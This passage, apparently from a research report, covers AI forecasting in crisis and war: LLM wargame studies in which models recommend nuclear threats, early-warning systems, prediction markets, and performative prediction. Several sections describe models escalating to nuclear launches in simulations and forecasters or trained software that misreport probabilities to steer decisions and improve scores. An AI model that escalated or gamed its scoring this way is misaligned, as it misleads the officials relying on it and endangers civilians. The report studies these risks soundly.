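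In each of the 76 scenarios about escalation, each model advised a nuclear-armed state either to take no forceful action, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons. The share of responses that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for Baidu's ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these responses recommended only a threat. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did.

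All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. In 24% of cases, the same model's five answers were split between nuclear and non-nuclear options. DeepSeek's answers split in this way on 42% of prompts and Gemini 3.1 Pro's on 13%. Gemini was the most consistent model, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

This instability limits what readers can conclude from Payne's quotations. A model that forecast an attack and then escalated might have held back on another run, even with the same forecast. The 43% figure does not carry over directly, because Payne's models had longer histories to work from and different instructions. The only way to learn how much their responses vary is to repeat the same turn many times.

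The country named in the question affected the models' answers more than the wording did. On average, the models chose the nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this bias, because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early.

Jensen and colleagues tested a change in wording that comes close to adding a warning. They inserted a sentence saying that the situation threatened the state's survival, followed by one that raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike. The nuclear-option rate rose by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five models. Because the two sentences always appeared together, the increases could have come from the sense of danger or from the mention of a nuclear strike. The benchmark also ends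 with the model's recommendation, so no opponent reacts to it.

### Prompts and settings that reduce escalation

Users can make some models less aggressive with simple changes. Elbaum and Panter repeated the neutral version of Rivera and colleagues' game with one small model, Mistral-7B. They lowered its temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks less likely words, from 1 to 0.01, and the average escalation score fell by 48%. At the original temperature, asking the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting cut the score by 57%.

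Another prompt asked the model to pursue its aims while reducing the chance of unwanted reactions from its adversaries. This is close to asking for a conditional forecast, since the model has to consider how others would respond to each move. This prompt lowered the score by 28%. Adding a short summary of research on escalation lowered it by only 8%.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results support a narrower claim. Escalation still rose during the game under every treatment, and they ran each version only ten times. They also gave the calming instructions to all eight nations and did not measure whether any nation achieved its aims. In Payne's games, a restrained model often lost to an unrestrained one, so calming only one side might have a very different effect.

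The language a model reasons in can affect whether it chooses a nuclear strike. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, scripted nine rounds of a board game and let the model choose only the tenth move. The model advised the only side with nuclear weapons, which could win immediately by launching them. When that side was already far ahead, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In another test with an English prompt, telling it to reason in Japanese instead of English reduced launches from 93% to 37%.

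Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. GPT-5.2 did so in at least 93% of runs in every version, although it had been the most restrained model in Payne's games without deadlines. Touchent had told it that its leaders expected to win, that this was the last round and that the enemy could not retaliate. The enemy had no nuclear weapons, so fear of a nuclear attack cannot explain these launches. Models can evidently escalate in such games without forecasting an attack.

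OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since Payne's study. Jensen's team and Touchent tested some models newer than Payne's versions of Claude and Gemini, but both still used GPT-5.2. The newer models were not consistently less aggressive. In English, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of Touchent's runs when its side was losing badly, and in none when its side was level or ahead. No one seems to have published comparable tests of the models released in autumn 2026.

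### The missing experiment

None of these studies changes a model's forecast while keeping everything else the same. In Payne's games, the same model produces both the forecast and the action from the same history. An opponent's nuclear threat might lead the model to predict an attack and, separately, to escalate. The prediction and the escalation would then appear together even if the forecast had no influence on the action.

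Payne's program would make a proper test fairly easy, because it already passes the forecast to the model as text before the model acts. Researchers could stop a game at a fixed turn, as Touchent did, and replace that text. A randomly chosen half of the runs would get a forecast that the opponent was about to attack, and the rest would get a forecast that it would hold its position. The history, instructions and time remaining would be the same in every run. The opponent would then see the model's action, but not the forecast, and choose its next move.

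Researchers would compare how often the opponent attacks on that next move. Suppose a forecast of attack raises the model's chance of making a nuclear threat from 20% to 50%, and a threat raises the opponent's chance of attacking from 10% to 30%. The forecast then raises the chance of an attack from 14% to 20%. It would be self-fulfilling, but its effect on attacks would be much smaller than the effect of either step. Researchers would need about 600 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, far more than the 21 games in Payne's tournament. If attacks became less frequent, the forecast would be self-defeating, because the threat had deterred the opponent.

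An earlier experiment tested whether a forecast changes the recipient's decision. In an imaginary crisis with North Korea, 113 human volunteers saw signs of low danger. Some also saw what they believed was an AI system's estimate of a 67% chance of attack, with advice to strike first. Of those who had found the system reliable in earlier rounds, 31% launched a nuclear strike, compared with 9% of those who had no system and 9% of those whose system had made an obvious error earlier. GPT-4 launched a strike in four out of ten runs when given the reliable system's estimate and in none when given no estimate.

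That experiment combined the forecast with a recommendation, so it can't separate the effects of the two. It also ended when the volunteer or model made a decision, before the opponent could respond. No published study appears to have randomly assigned forecasts and tracked their effects through to the opponent's response.

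## AI systems for strategic warning and the reactions they provoke

Strategic warning is intelligence that alerts leaders to a coming attack or crisis early enough for them to act. AI systems now contribute to it. Unlike the language models in crisis games, these systems forecast events in real countries, for people who can send aid, reinforce a garrison or put an army on alert. How much a forecast can change events depends on which of these actions its readers can take and how the other side responds.

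### What existing systems forecast

The best-documented system is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), run by Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO). Every month it forecasts, up to three years ahead, how many people will die in fighting that involves a government. It makes these forecasts for countries worldwide and for squares of land about 55 kilometres wide. Its data include past violence, economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. All of its forecasts and the code behind them are public, according to PRIO (2026).

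PRIO (2025) reports that VIEWS correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six in 2023. But large wars tend to continue from one year to the next, so repeating the previous year's list would probably have worked fairly well too. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier competition in which most models did worse than a forecast of no change. The models were especially bad at predicting new conflicts in peaceful places. Such outbreaks are rare, since 87% of the monthly records for countries and 99% of those for grid squares contain no deaths.

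Much of these models' predictive power seems to come from the persistence of violence. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) describes a model that used only past patterns of conflict but outperformed the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also had political and economic data, on the measure that both projects treat as most important. VIEWS can also forecast danger over too wide an area. On the Kenya–Somalia border in early 2023, it forecast more than seven deaths in each of 19 grid squares, but only seven squares had that many, according to *The geometry of conflict* (2026).

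A forecast of the average number of deaths can hide the risk that matters most, a massacre. A 1% chance of 120 deaths and a 60% chance of two deaths both average 1.2. Hegre and colleagues therefore asked 13 research teams to forecast the range of possible death tolls and the probability of each.

UN agencies and governments consult VIEWS forecasts, but Hegre and colleagues think the forecasts are more likely to help reduce the harm from a conflict than to prevent the conflict. Sending food and medicine early would seldom change how many people die in the fighting, so researchers can usually check these forecasts against events. A detection loop is still possible, because VIEWS learns from death counts that rely heavily on news reports, and a forecast could attract reporters to an area where deaths had previously gone unrecorded. No study seems to have measured this effect.

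American intelligence officers in Afghanistan developed Raven Sentry in 2019 and 2020 to forecast insurgent attacks on district and provincial centres. It combined records of past attacks with weather data, news, social media and commercial satellite images, and alerted analysts to places at higher risk. Colonel Thomas Spahr, an intelligence officer who worked on the project, later wrote that by October 2020 it was about 70% accurate, similar to human analysts, and that it worked much faster than they did. Its use ended when American forces left in 2021.

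The 70% figure is hard to interpret because some apparent errors may have been correct warnings of planned attacks, which insurgents called off after the garrison brought in reinforcements.

Companies also sell software that simulates how leaders make decisions. The American start-up Anadyr Horizon has built a program called North Star, which runs simulated leaders through a crisis many times to show how they might react to a policy such as new sanctions. No independent test of its accuracy appears to be public. Testing it would be difficult because a government can adopt only one of the simulated policies and never learns whether the forecasts for the others were right.

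Repeating a simulation shows how much its results vary, but does not correct mistaken assumptions about the leader it models. Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025), in *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, point out that leaders may act impulsively or deceive others about their intentions, and that even good secret intelligence often cannot reveal what they will do. They also mention Rhombus Power, a company whose AI reportedly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine, though one correct forecast does not show how often the company's other warnings come true.

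### A plan for AI warning

The Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, and Britain's Alan Turing Institute reported in April 2025 that no AI system could consistently predict geopolitical flashpoints with high accuracy (*Applying AI to Strategic Warning*). AI forecasting has improved since then. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes AI forecasts of world events as about as accurate as those of experts. But surprise attacks are so rare that good average accuracy across many questions reveals little about how well a system would predict one.

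Balakrishnan and colleagues propose that American and British intelligence agencies build a warning system in three phases. They estimated the cost of each phase by comparing it with similar government organisations.

| Phase | Main task | Staff | Start-up cost | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collect and label data on past conflicts | 40–300 | Under $10 million | $10–60 million |
| 2 | Run many specialised models and compare their forecasts | 1,200–1,300 | $220–560 million | $240–460 million |
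| 3 | Build one large simulation of how conflicts develop | 400–600 | $520–1,060 million | $80–120 million |

In the first phase, the agencies would collect data on tens of thousands of conflicts and unstable situations, including the events that triggered violence and the beliefs and biases of leaders. Sources might include leaked documents and dating apps, which can reveal where soldiers are. In the second phase, some models would search public sources across regions, while others would use secret intelligence about particular groups or people. Human analysts would compare the results. At this stage the models would only have to be thought-provoking, not accurate. The final simulation would run tens of thousands of times, using artificial data to supplement the limited historical record.

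One proposed test gives a model only the information available before Pearl Harbor or the attacks of 11 September 2001 and checks whether it predicts them. A test made up only of disasters would favour a model that always raises the alarm, so it would also need cases in which no conflict followed, which Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest including. But some crises stayed peaceful because somebody acted on a warning, and a model trained on them could learn to treat their warning signs as harmless.

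### When the records teach the wrong lesson

Human analysts faced this problem long before AI. In the spring of 1973, Israel called up some of its reservists because Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, but no attack came. Similar signs appeared that October, but Israel's leaders did not order a full mobilisation until the morning Egypt and Syria attacked. The expensive spring alarm had made them more reluctant to act. That alarm looked false, but Egypt might have intended to attack in the spring and then changed its plans.

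A mistaken warning can also be counted as correct if a frightened rival mobilises in response to it. An invented example shows how these errors combine. A government faces 200 crises, half with ambitious rivals and half with frightened ones. Ambitious rivals make a hostile move, such as massing troops on the border, in 50 of their 100 crises if the government does nothing, but in only 10 if it strengthens its forces. Frightened rivals do so in 10 of their 100 crises if the government does nothing, but in 50 if it strengthens its forces.

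The government strengthens its forces whenever its model gives at least a 25% chance of a hostile move. At first the model can't distinguish the two kinds of rival, so it gives every crisis the average chance, 30%. Analysts retrain each new version on the latest 200 crises, and later versions can tell the two kinds apart.

| Version of the model | Estimate for ambitious rivals | Estimate for frightened rivals | Moves by ambitious rivals | Moves by frightened rivals | Total |
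|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model, no response | – | – | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| First | 30% | 30% | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Second | 10% | 50% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Third | 50% | 50% | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Of the first version's 100 warnings about ambitious rivals, 90 look like false alarms, but in 40 of those cases the government's response prevented a hostile move. Half of the warnings about frightened rivals look correct, but the response provoked 40 of those 50 hostile moves. Retraining on these records makes the second version stop warning about rivals that a stronger defence deters and keep warning about rivals that such a defence provokes.

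Hostile moves then rise from 60 to 100, yet the share of warnings that come true also rises, from 30% to 50%. A government that judged the model by that share would think retraining had helped. The third version warns about ambitious rivals again, and the model then alternates between the second and third versions. Its estimate for frightened rivals stays at 50% and is perfectly calibrated.

The best policy would be to strengthen defences only against ambitious rivals, which would reduce the total to 20 hostile moves. But once the model is in use, the government never leaves the frightened rivals alone, so the new records contain no evidence of how peaceful those rivals would be if it did. A conditional forecast, with a separate estimate for each possible response, would need that evidence.

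Real agencies have far fewer cases, and their analysts can use knowledge that the invented model lacks. The danger would be greatest in a system that retrained often and automatically. Balakrishnan and colleagues want their models to be retrained overnight under human supervision. The supervisors would need to know what their own government did after each warning and whether an attack followed.

### Publishing a forecast to prevent an invasion

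Governments sometimes publish a forecast in the hope of preventing what it predicts. In late 2021 and early 2022, the United States and Britain released unusually detailed intelligence about Russia's plans to invade Ukraine. American officials said in December that Russia was planning an offensive with up to 175,000 troops. They later warned that Russia might stage an attack as a pretext, perhaps using a faked video, and Britain named a Ukrainian politician it believed Moscow was considering as the country's new leader.

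On 17 February 2022, a week before Russia invaded Ukraine, US Secretary of State Antony Blinken told the UN Security Council how he expected the invasion to unfold. He said he would be relieved if Russia proved the predictions wrong, and would accept the criticism that followed. He was acknowledging that a warning that prevented the invasion could look like a false alarm.

The disclosures did not prevent the invasion, and there is little sign that they caused it, since Russia had been massing troops for months and President Biden had said that American forces would not fight in Ukraine. Russia would probably have invaded even if Washington had kept the intelligence secret, so by Biggs's test the disclosures were probably not a self-fulfilling prophecy.

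The disclosures may have achieved more with other audiences. They made it harder for Russia to use a staged incident to justify war, and they gave allies time to prepare sanctions and send weapons. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the invasion itself, which also united Ukraine's supporters. Some allies, including France and Germany, remained doubtful until shortly before the invasion, partly because they remembered the false American claims about Iraq's weapons in 2003.

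The public warnings also hurt the country they were meant to protect. In January, President Zelensky complained that talk of imminent war was causing panic and damaging Ukraine's economy. He later told *The Washington Post* that warning the population openly from the previous October would have cost the country $7 billion a month. A public warning can do this damage whether or not an invasion follows.

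The American forecast was right about the invasion, but many officials also expected Kyiv to fall within days. Governments that believed this had less reason to send heavy weapons, so the prediction of a Russian victory could have made one more likely. Ukraine's resistance in the first weeks changed those expectations before they could have their full effect.

### Bets on war

Prediction markets produce public forecasts from bets. On sites such as Polymarket, a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 20 cents implies a chance of about 20%. Someone with a million contracts gains an average of $10,000 for each percentage point they add to the chance of a payout. They could do this by making the event more likely, or by making the site more likely to rule that it happened.

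This worry is older than the current markets. In 2003 the Pentagon abandoned plans for a market on events in the Middle East after senators objected that terrorists could profit from their own attacks. No one is known to have started an attack to win a bet, but people have made money in other ways.

The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, publishes maps of the front line in Ukraine, which Polymarket has used to settle bets. In November 2025, just before a bet on the town of Myrnohrad was due to end, someone edited a map without authorisation to show a Russian advance there. The institute later removed the edit. This was a version of the labelling route, since an altered record could make a forecast appear to have come true without the bet causing any soldiers to move.

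Disputes over contracts can have a similar effect. In March 2025, Polymarket paid traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump, although no agreement had been signed. Holders of a digital token decide such disputes by voting, and one large holder reportedly controlled about a quarter of the votes. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) explains that prices on such sites partly reflect how traders expect the voters to rule, which a casual reader will not notice.

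Traders with secret information can make a prediction market's price more accurate, but their bets can also reveal a planned operation. In January 2026, an anonymous Polymarket user made more than $400,000 by betting that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would lose power, shortly before American forces captured him. If the target of such an operation notices the price rising and escapes, the forecast becomes self-defeating.

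A prediction market's price can also influence people who have not placed bets. In Nechepurenko's model, an outcome depends on both underlying conditions and the price, so the forecast can fulfil or defeat itself. The effect should be strongest when the price is public, people trust it, it does not quickly reverse, and no other forecast competes with it.

Nechepurenko estimates how much influence a price change might have by multiplying three measures: whether the change lasts, whether traders mostly agree on its direction, and how widely the trading is spread among them. In the 2024 American election, Donald Trump's prediction-market price rose by about 11 cents after the June debate and by about the same amount after the July assassination attempt. The first rise shrank to two cents within four hours and scored about 0.15. The second lasted and scored about 0.68, so it should have influenced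 people more. But the scores relied on an assumption about how concentrated trading was, and Nechepurenko did not test whether they predicted anyone's behaviour.

Polymarket, the most visible prediction market, may also be a poor guide. Nechepurenko cites a study of the 2024 elections in which 67% of Polymarket's markets predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 93% on the much smaller site PredictIt. Prices in war markets could influence events more or less than prices in election markets do. A handful of leaders can start a war, so a price would need to influence only a few people, but those leaders also have their own intelligence services and less reason to rely on a betting site.

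### What practitioners expect

Many people who work in national security want AI to help with warning. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 practitioners and experts, most of them current or former American officials, between April and July 2026 for *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Asked where AI could help national security most, 78% chose cybersecurity and 73% chose intelligence analysis and early warning, the two most common answers. Respondents hoped that AI would find connections in large amounts of data and give leaders more time to act.

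They were less optimistic about its effect on relations between the United States and China. 54% thought AI would increase the risk of escalation, while only 7% thought it would reduce it. When asked about military uses of AI, 62% ranked decisions moving too fast for human commanders among their top three concerns.

Forty-two respondents chose to complete a section on nuclear weapons. Of these, 62% put mistaken or ambiguous AI warnings and recommendations among their top three risks. The same share chose automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily, among leaders under time pressure. One respondent feared "making AI a single point of failure in warning", and another worried that leaders would be overconfident in AI predictions of how an adversary would respond.

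The survey measures opinion, not how often these failures happen. Its participants were not a random sample of national security officials, and its funder, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Even so, the answers show that practitioners see early warning both as one of AI's main benefits and as a possible cause of accidental war.

### The case for better warning

Governments without AI warning systems still rely on human forecasts, which can create the same feedback loops, as those of Soviet intelligence officers did in Operation RYAN. Balakrishnan and colleagues argue that human analysts also run short of time, miss useful data and cling to old assumptions. Software that monitors neglected regions could free some analysts to examine the most dangerous cases more carefully.

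Pruet and colleagues note that a state that cannot see what a rival is doing may fear the worst and strike first. Better information could show that the rival's forces are staying in their barracks. But a government could also conclude from better information that it can win, or discover a weakness it is tempted to exploit, so more accurate warning does not always make war less likely.

The timing of a warning matters as well as its accuracy. A leader who expects an attack within hours may see no choice but to put forces on alert, while one warned months earlier can send diplomats, reassure a frightened rival or quietly strengthen defences. One survey respondent wrote that "preventing a conflict is orders of magnitude cheaper than fighting one." Earlier warning helps prevent conflict only if leaders use the extra time for something other than mobilising sooner.

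## Designing warning systems that account for their own effects

Conditional forecasts, which give a separate probability of attack for each possible response, would help a government distinguish attacks it could deter from those it would provoke. Good conditional forecasts are hard to produce, though, and a government still needs sensible rules for acting on them.

### A separate forecast for each action

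Suppose analysts are unsure whether a rival is ambitious or frightened. Stronger defences would deter an ambitious rival but provoke a frightened one. The analysts estimate the chance of attack for each kind of rival and each possible response.

| | Mobilise | Wait | Negotiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rival is ambitious | 20% | 60% | 50% |
| If the rival is frightened | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Overall, with a 40% chance that it is ambitious | 38% | 30% | 23% |
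| Overall, with a 70% chance that it is ambitious | 29% | 45% | 36.5% |

Negotiating carries the lowest risk if the chance of ambition is 40%, and mobilising does if it is 70%. The two are equally risky at 60%, so leaders can see that the most important question is whether the chance is above or below that level, and ask for more intelligence about it.

A single forecast would hide all this, because analysts would have to assume one of the three responses. If they assumed mobilisation in the 40% case, they would report a 38% risk. A leader might then mobilise because 38% sounds alarming, although mobilising is what makes the risk so high.

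The action with the lowest risk of attack is not always the best one, because an attack does more damage to a country that has not mobilised. If an attack does 100 units of damage to a mobilised country and 150 to an unmobilised one, the expected damage in the 40% case is 34.5 units for negotiating, 38 for mobilising and 45 for waiting. If an attack on an unmobilised country does 200 units of damage, the expected damage for negotiating rises to 46 and mobilising becomes the best choice.

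Climate scientists face a similar problem, according to the essay *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*. They worry that if their forecasts allow for future cuts in emissions, people will feel less pressure to make those cuts. They can avoid this by publishing separate forecasts with and without the cuts.

*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak is above 50%, and distancing always prevents the outbreak. No single forecast can then be right, as with the government that prevented every attack it thought likely. But a forecaster who says that an outbreak is certain without distancing and impossible with it will be right whatever officials do.

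Boeken and colleagues prove that a diagram of causes and effects can alone guarantee that a correct conditional forecast exists under two conditions: the forecast must affect the outcome only through the action, and no hidden cause may affect both the action and the outcome.

A crisis between states can easily break both conditions. If a forecast leaks, the rival may react to the forecast itself. A spy's report about the rival's plans may persuade a leader to mobilise, so that the same plans lead to both the mobilisation and the attack. "Mobilise" may also mean a much larger operation after a 90% forecast than after a 40% one. Analysts can reduce these problems by keeping forecasts secret, recording the intelligence behind each decision, and defining actions narrowly, for example as calling up 20,000 reservists and keeping them 100 kilometres from the border.

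### Why past crises rarely supply the numbers

Historical records are a poor source for conditional forecasts because governments choose their actions in response to the risks they see. Suppose a government mobilised in the 40 past crises that looked most dangerous and waited in the other 60. Attacks followed 24 of the mobilisations and six of the waits, so mobilising seems to raise the risk from 10% to 60%. But if 32 of the 40 dangerous crises would have ended in an attack without mobilisation, then mobilising prevented eight attacks, and the records would look the same.

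*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) studies this problem for predictions in general. If a fixed formula turns the facts of a case into a prediction, the same facts always come with the same prediction, so nobody can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the facts without further assumptions.

Researchers can separate a prediction's effect on the outcome from the effect of the facts behind it in three situations. In the simplest, the predictions include some randomness. In the second, the model reports only categories, such as "low" and "high". Crises with estimated risks of 49% and 51% are almost alike, so if only the second gets the "high" label, a sudden jump in attacks at the cut-off reveals the label's effect. In the third, the prediction depends on the facts in a more complicated way than the outcome does.

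Warnings of war may well satisfy the second condition, but very few crises fall close to any cut-off. Forecasts for negotiation are especially hard to ground in evidence because, as Balakrishnan and colleagues note, hardly anyone systematically collects data on what stabilises a country after a crisis.

For most crises, then, conditional probabilities will be expert judgements. Analysts who estimate them still have to state how they think the rival will respond to each action, and colleagues can challenge those views.

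### Keeping a record of forecasts and actions

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues stress that their methods work only if the predictions were saved when they were made. An agency that keeps the facts and outcomes of each crisis but overwrites its old forecasts cannot study their influence. A useful log would record the time and probability of each forecast, who saw it, what they did next, and what else their own side was doing.

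The survey *Performative Prediction* gives the example of a school system that warns teachers which pupils may drop out. If the system works, the pupils it flags are at higher risk, but being flagged makes them less likely to drop out. Researchers who have only the pupils' grades and the list of those who dropped out cannot separate the pupils' original risk from the effect of being flagged.

The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board found a similar gap when it reviewed the Soviet war scare of 1983. American commanders had considerable freedom in how they exercised their forces. Many officials told the Board that they could not match secret American operations with the Soviet activity that might have been a response to them. A later intelligence estimate treated the war scare as serious but did not try to match the two.

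A joint log of American exercises and Soviet alerts would have shown whether the alerts tended to follow the exercises, though it would not have proved that the exercises caused them. Keeping the log would have taken almost no effort.

### Testing data for the influence of predictions

Ordinary monitoring software does not distinguish changes in data caused by a model's predictions from changes with other causes. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024) presents a test called CheckerBoard for detecting the prediction-caused changes, known as "performative drift".

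CheckerBoard temporarily replaces the model's predictions with an arbitrary pattern. It divides cases into groups by some feature, such as income, and predicts "yes" for one group and "no" for the next. After a fixed number of cases, typically 1,000, it swaps the predictions. If a prediction encourages more cases of the same kind, a group should grow while it receives that prediction and stop growing after the swap. Changes with other causes are unlikely to match the timing of the swaps.

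The researchers added artificial feedback to three real datasets. The test detected all but the weakest feedback almost every time in the water quality and loan data, but it failed completely on credit card data in which only 0.172% of transactions were fraudulent. It raised a false alarm in up to 20% of simulation runs without feedback. It works badly once a model has reached a stable state, because the model's predictions no longer change the data.

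A standard detector that watches for rising error missed the feedback in every simulation, since self-fulfilling predictions can make a model's error fall.

Gower-Winter and colleagues had to add the feedback themselves because they knew of no real dataset with confirmed performative drift. Their test also requires deliberately wrong predictions. A company could accept this for product recommendations, but an intelligence agency could not send its government false warnings of attack. Wars are also too rare for a method that used 100,000 cases in each run. The test is better suited to systems such as fraud detection or cargo screening, if serious cases are common enough.

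### Withholding a response at random

Past records don't show whether responding to warnings prevents threats or creates them. Choosing at random which warnings to answer could in principle settle this, but comparable crises are too rare for such a trial, and ignoring a single accurate warning could leave a country undefended.

A government also could not credibly promise to obey the lottery. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) describes this as a general weakness of schemes that reward honest conditional forecasts by giving every action some chance of being chosen. People often cannot commit to taking a very bad action if a random draw selects it. Making bad actions extremely unlikely does not solve the problem, because a government that takes an action in one crisis out of 100 needs hundreds of crises to learn anything about that action.

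Agencies can randomise smaller decisions more safely. If two regions seem equally dangerous and there is only enough satellite time for one, an agency loses nothing by choosing at random, and it can then measure how much extra observation adds to the record of threats. It could show a model's forecasts to half of its analyst teams and compare their advice with that of the other teams. It could also run a new model for a year and store the forecasts without showing them to anyone, which gives a baseline from a period when the model had no influence.

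These experiments would measure detection and analysts' behaviour fairly well, but they would provide much less evidence about how a rival government responds to mobilisation.

### When rising accuracy means more harm

A harmful model can stay accurate in use, as in the radiotherapy example of van Amsterdam and colleagues. An agency that cannot run a trial therefore cannot rely on continued accuracy alone to show that a model is harmless.

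They measure accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen case in which the event happened than to a randomly chosen case in which it did not, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They work out what a change in the AUC implies in a simple setting, where a model divides cases into two groups that its users previously treated the same way. The table applies their results to a government that starts mobilising only in high-risk crises.

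| Policy before the model | AUC after the model is in use | Effect of using the model |
|---|---|---|
| Never mobilised | Rises | Harmful |
| Never mobilised | Falls | Beneficial |
| Always mobilised | Rises | Beneficial |
| Always mobilised | Falls | Harmful |

For example, suppose that without mobilisation half of all crises have a 20% chance of attack and the other half have a 40% chance. A model that tells the two groups apart has an AUC of 0.62. If mobilising in the high-risk crises provokes rivals and raises the risk there to 60%, the AUC rises to 0.71. If mobilising deters rivals and lowers the risk to 25%, the AUC falls to 0.54. Choosing between models by AUC alone would therefore favour the one that makes attacks more likely.

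In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could keep or improve their AUC under ordinary conditions, without extreme treatment effects. Yet the guidance they reviewed from American and European medical regulators focused on monitoring predictive performance. The researchers recommend also tracking patients' outcomes and changes in treatment.

For a warning system, that means counting attacks and hostile moves as well as correct forecasts. The table itself is less useful outside medicine, because few governments have responded to every past crisis in the same way, and the mix of crises changes over time.

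### Scores that reward steering

Agencies can also reward forecasters for accuracy, or train software to maximise an accuracy score. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters expect the best score if they report what they believe. This is guaranteed only if the forecast does not affect the event.

Squared error, a common proper scoring rule, shows what goes wrong. If an event has probability p and the forecast is F, the average squared error is

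(F − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first term measures how far the forecast is from the event's true probability, p. The second measures how unpredictable the event is, and is largest when p is one half. Any forecaster can reduce the first term, but only one who influences the event can reduce the second, by making the event almost certain or almost impossible. That is why announcing that war was certain scored best in the earlier attack example.

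Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper that forecasts a bank run. If it announces a probability F, the true probability becomes

p = F − 1.5(F − 0.1)(F − 0.6)(F − 0.9).

Announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run makes that the actual chance. Announcing 100%, however, gives the lowest average squared error. It makes a run 94.6% likely, for an average error of 0.054, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10% or 90%. A forecaster paid according to this score would therefore do best by announcing that a run was certain.

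They prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has a problem of this kind. Under such a rule, a forecaster who cannot influence the outcome gets a strictly better expected score by being honest. But for each rule there are situations in which the best-scoring forecast differs from what the forecaster believes will happen once it is issued, even if only one honest forecast exists.

If there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a designer can choose a scoring rule that makes the gap between the forecast and the true probability as small as they want. Under this rule, the penalty for a small error grows with the probability p in proportion to e^(Kp), where the designer chooses K. If raising the forecast by one point changes the true probability by at most L points, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most L/K.

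This solution has a serious practical flaw. With L = 0.6, as in the attack example, keeping the error below one percentage point requires K = 60. The rule then penalises the same small mistake about 22,000 times as heavily at a probability of two thirds as at one half, so the forecaster has almost no reason to be careful at one half. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule with such a guarantee becomes exponentially more uneven as the guarantee gets tighter. If several honest forecasts exist, the rule also favours either the highest or the lowest of them. In the bank example, a badly chosen rule would favour a 90% chance of a run over a 10% chance.

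When a forecast can influence events and there are three or more possible outcomes, such as peace, a border clash and a full-scale attack, no proper scoring rule can make the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the true probabilities arbitrarily small. In 948 simulated situations with five outcomes, the gap averaged 0.10, which is about what results from overstating one outcome's probability by seven percentage points and understating another's by seven.

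### Rewarding honest advice about actions

Conditional forecasts remove some of this influence but give the forecaster another way to steer which action the government takes. Hudson illustrates the problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm, restated here as a choice in a crisis. Negotiating has a 50% chance of keeping the peace and mobilising has a 25% chance. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. If the forecaster is honest, the government negotiates and the expected score is −0.69. If the forecaster lies and gives negotiation only a 20% chance, the government mobilises and the expected score improves to −0.56, because the result of mobilising is easier to predict. Nobody finds out that the forecast was false, because the government never negotiates.

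Hudson proposes hiring at least two forecasters and paying each by how far their score exceeds the average of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the government towards a predictable action, because that improves everyone's score. For each action, the government believes the most favourable forecast it receives. If one forecaster understates the prospects for negotiation, a rival can report them honestly, persuade the government to negotiate, and score higher. If one exaggerates them, a rival can give the honest figure and score higher once the outcome is known.

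Hudson proves that when no forecaster can gain by changing their forecasts while the others keep theirs, the government chooses the action it would prefer if it knew the true probabilities. But the proof assumes that every forecaster knows those probabilities, and the only experiments so far have used software in a toy environment. A government may also struggle to believe the more hopeful of two forecasts in a crisis. It can use the average of the two forecasts instead if its preferences satisfy a standard condition on choices under risk.

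Another approach is to reward forecasters for how well the government's decision turns out, plus a smaller reward for accuracy. This gives forecasters a reason to help the government choose well, and Boeken and colleagues prove that it also encourages correct forecasts if the forecast affects the outcome only through that decision. But the government has to assign a numerical value to every possible outcome, including a war.

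Boeken and colleagues also propose scoring only the gap between the forecast (F) and the true probability (p), which removes the reward for making events predictable. With squared error, this means estimating (F − p)². If two independent cases have the same forecast and the same true probability, the product of their errors equals (F − p)² on average. Lenders can find such pairs among thousands of similar cases, but no intelligence agency has many pairs of matching crises. An honest forecast of war also scores the same as an honest forecast of peace.

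Steering can arise without anyone intending it. Hudson points out that selection can favour it, for example when companies compete to sell the most accurate software. An agency that each year kept the model with the best record and replaced the rest could end up with one that made crises easier to predict.

### Several explanations, each with a cost

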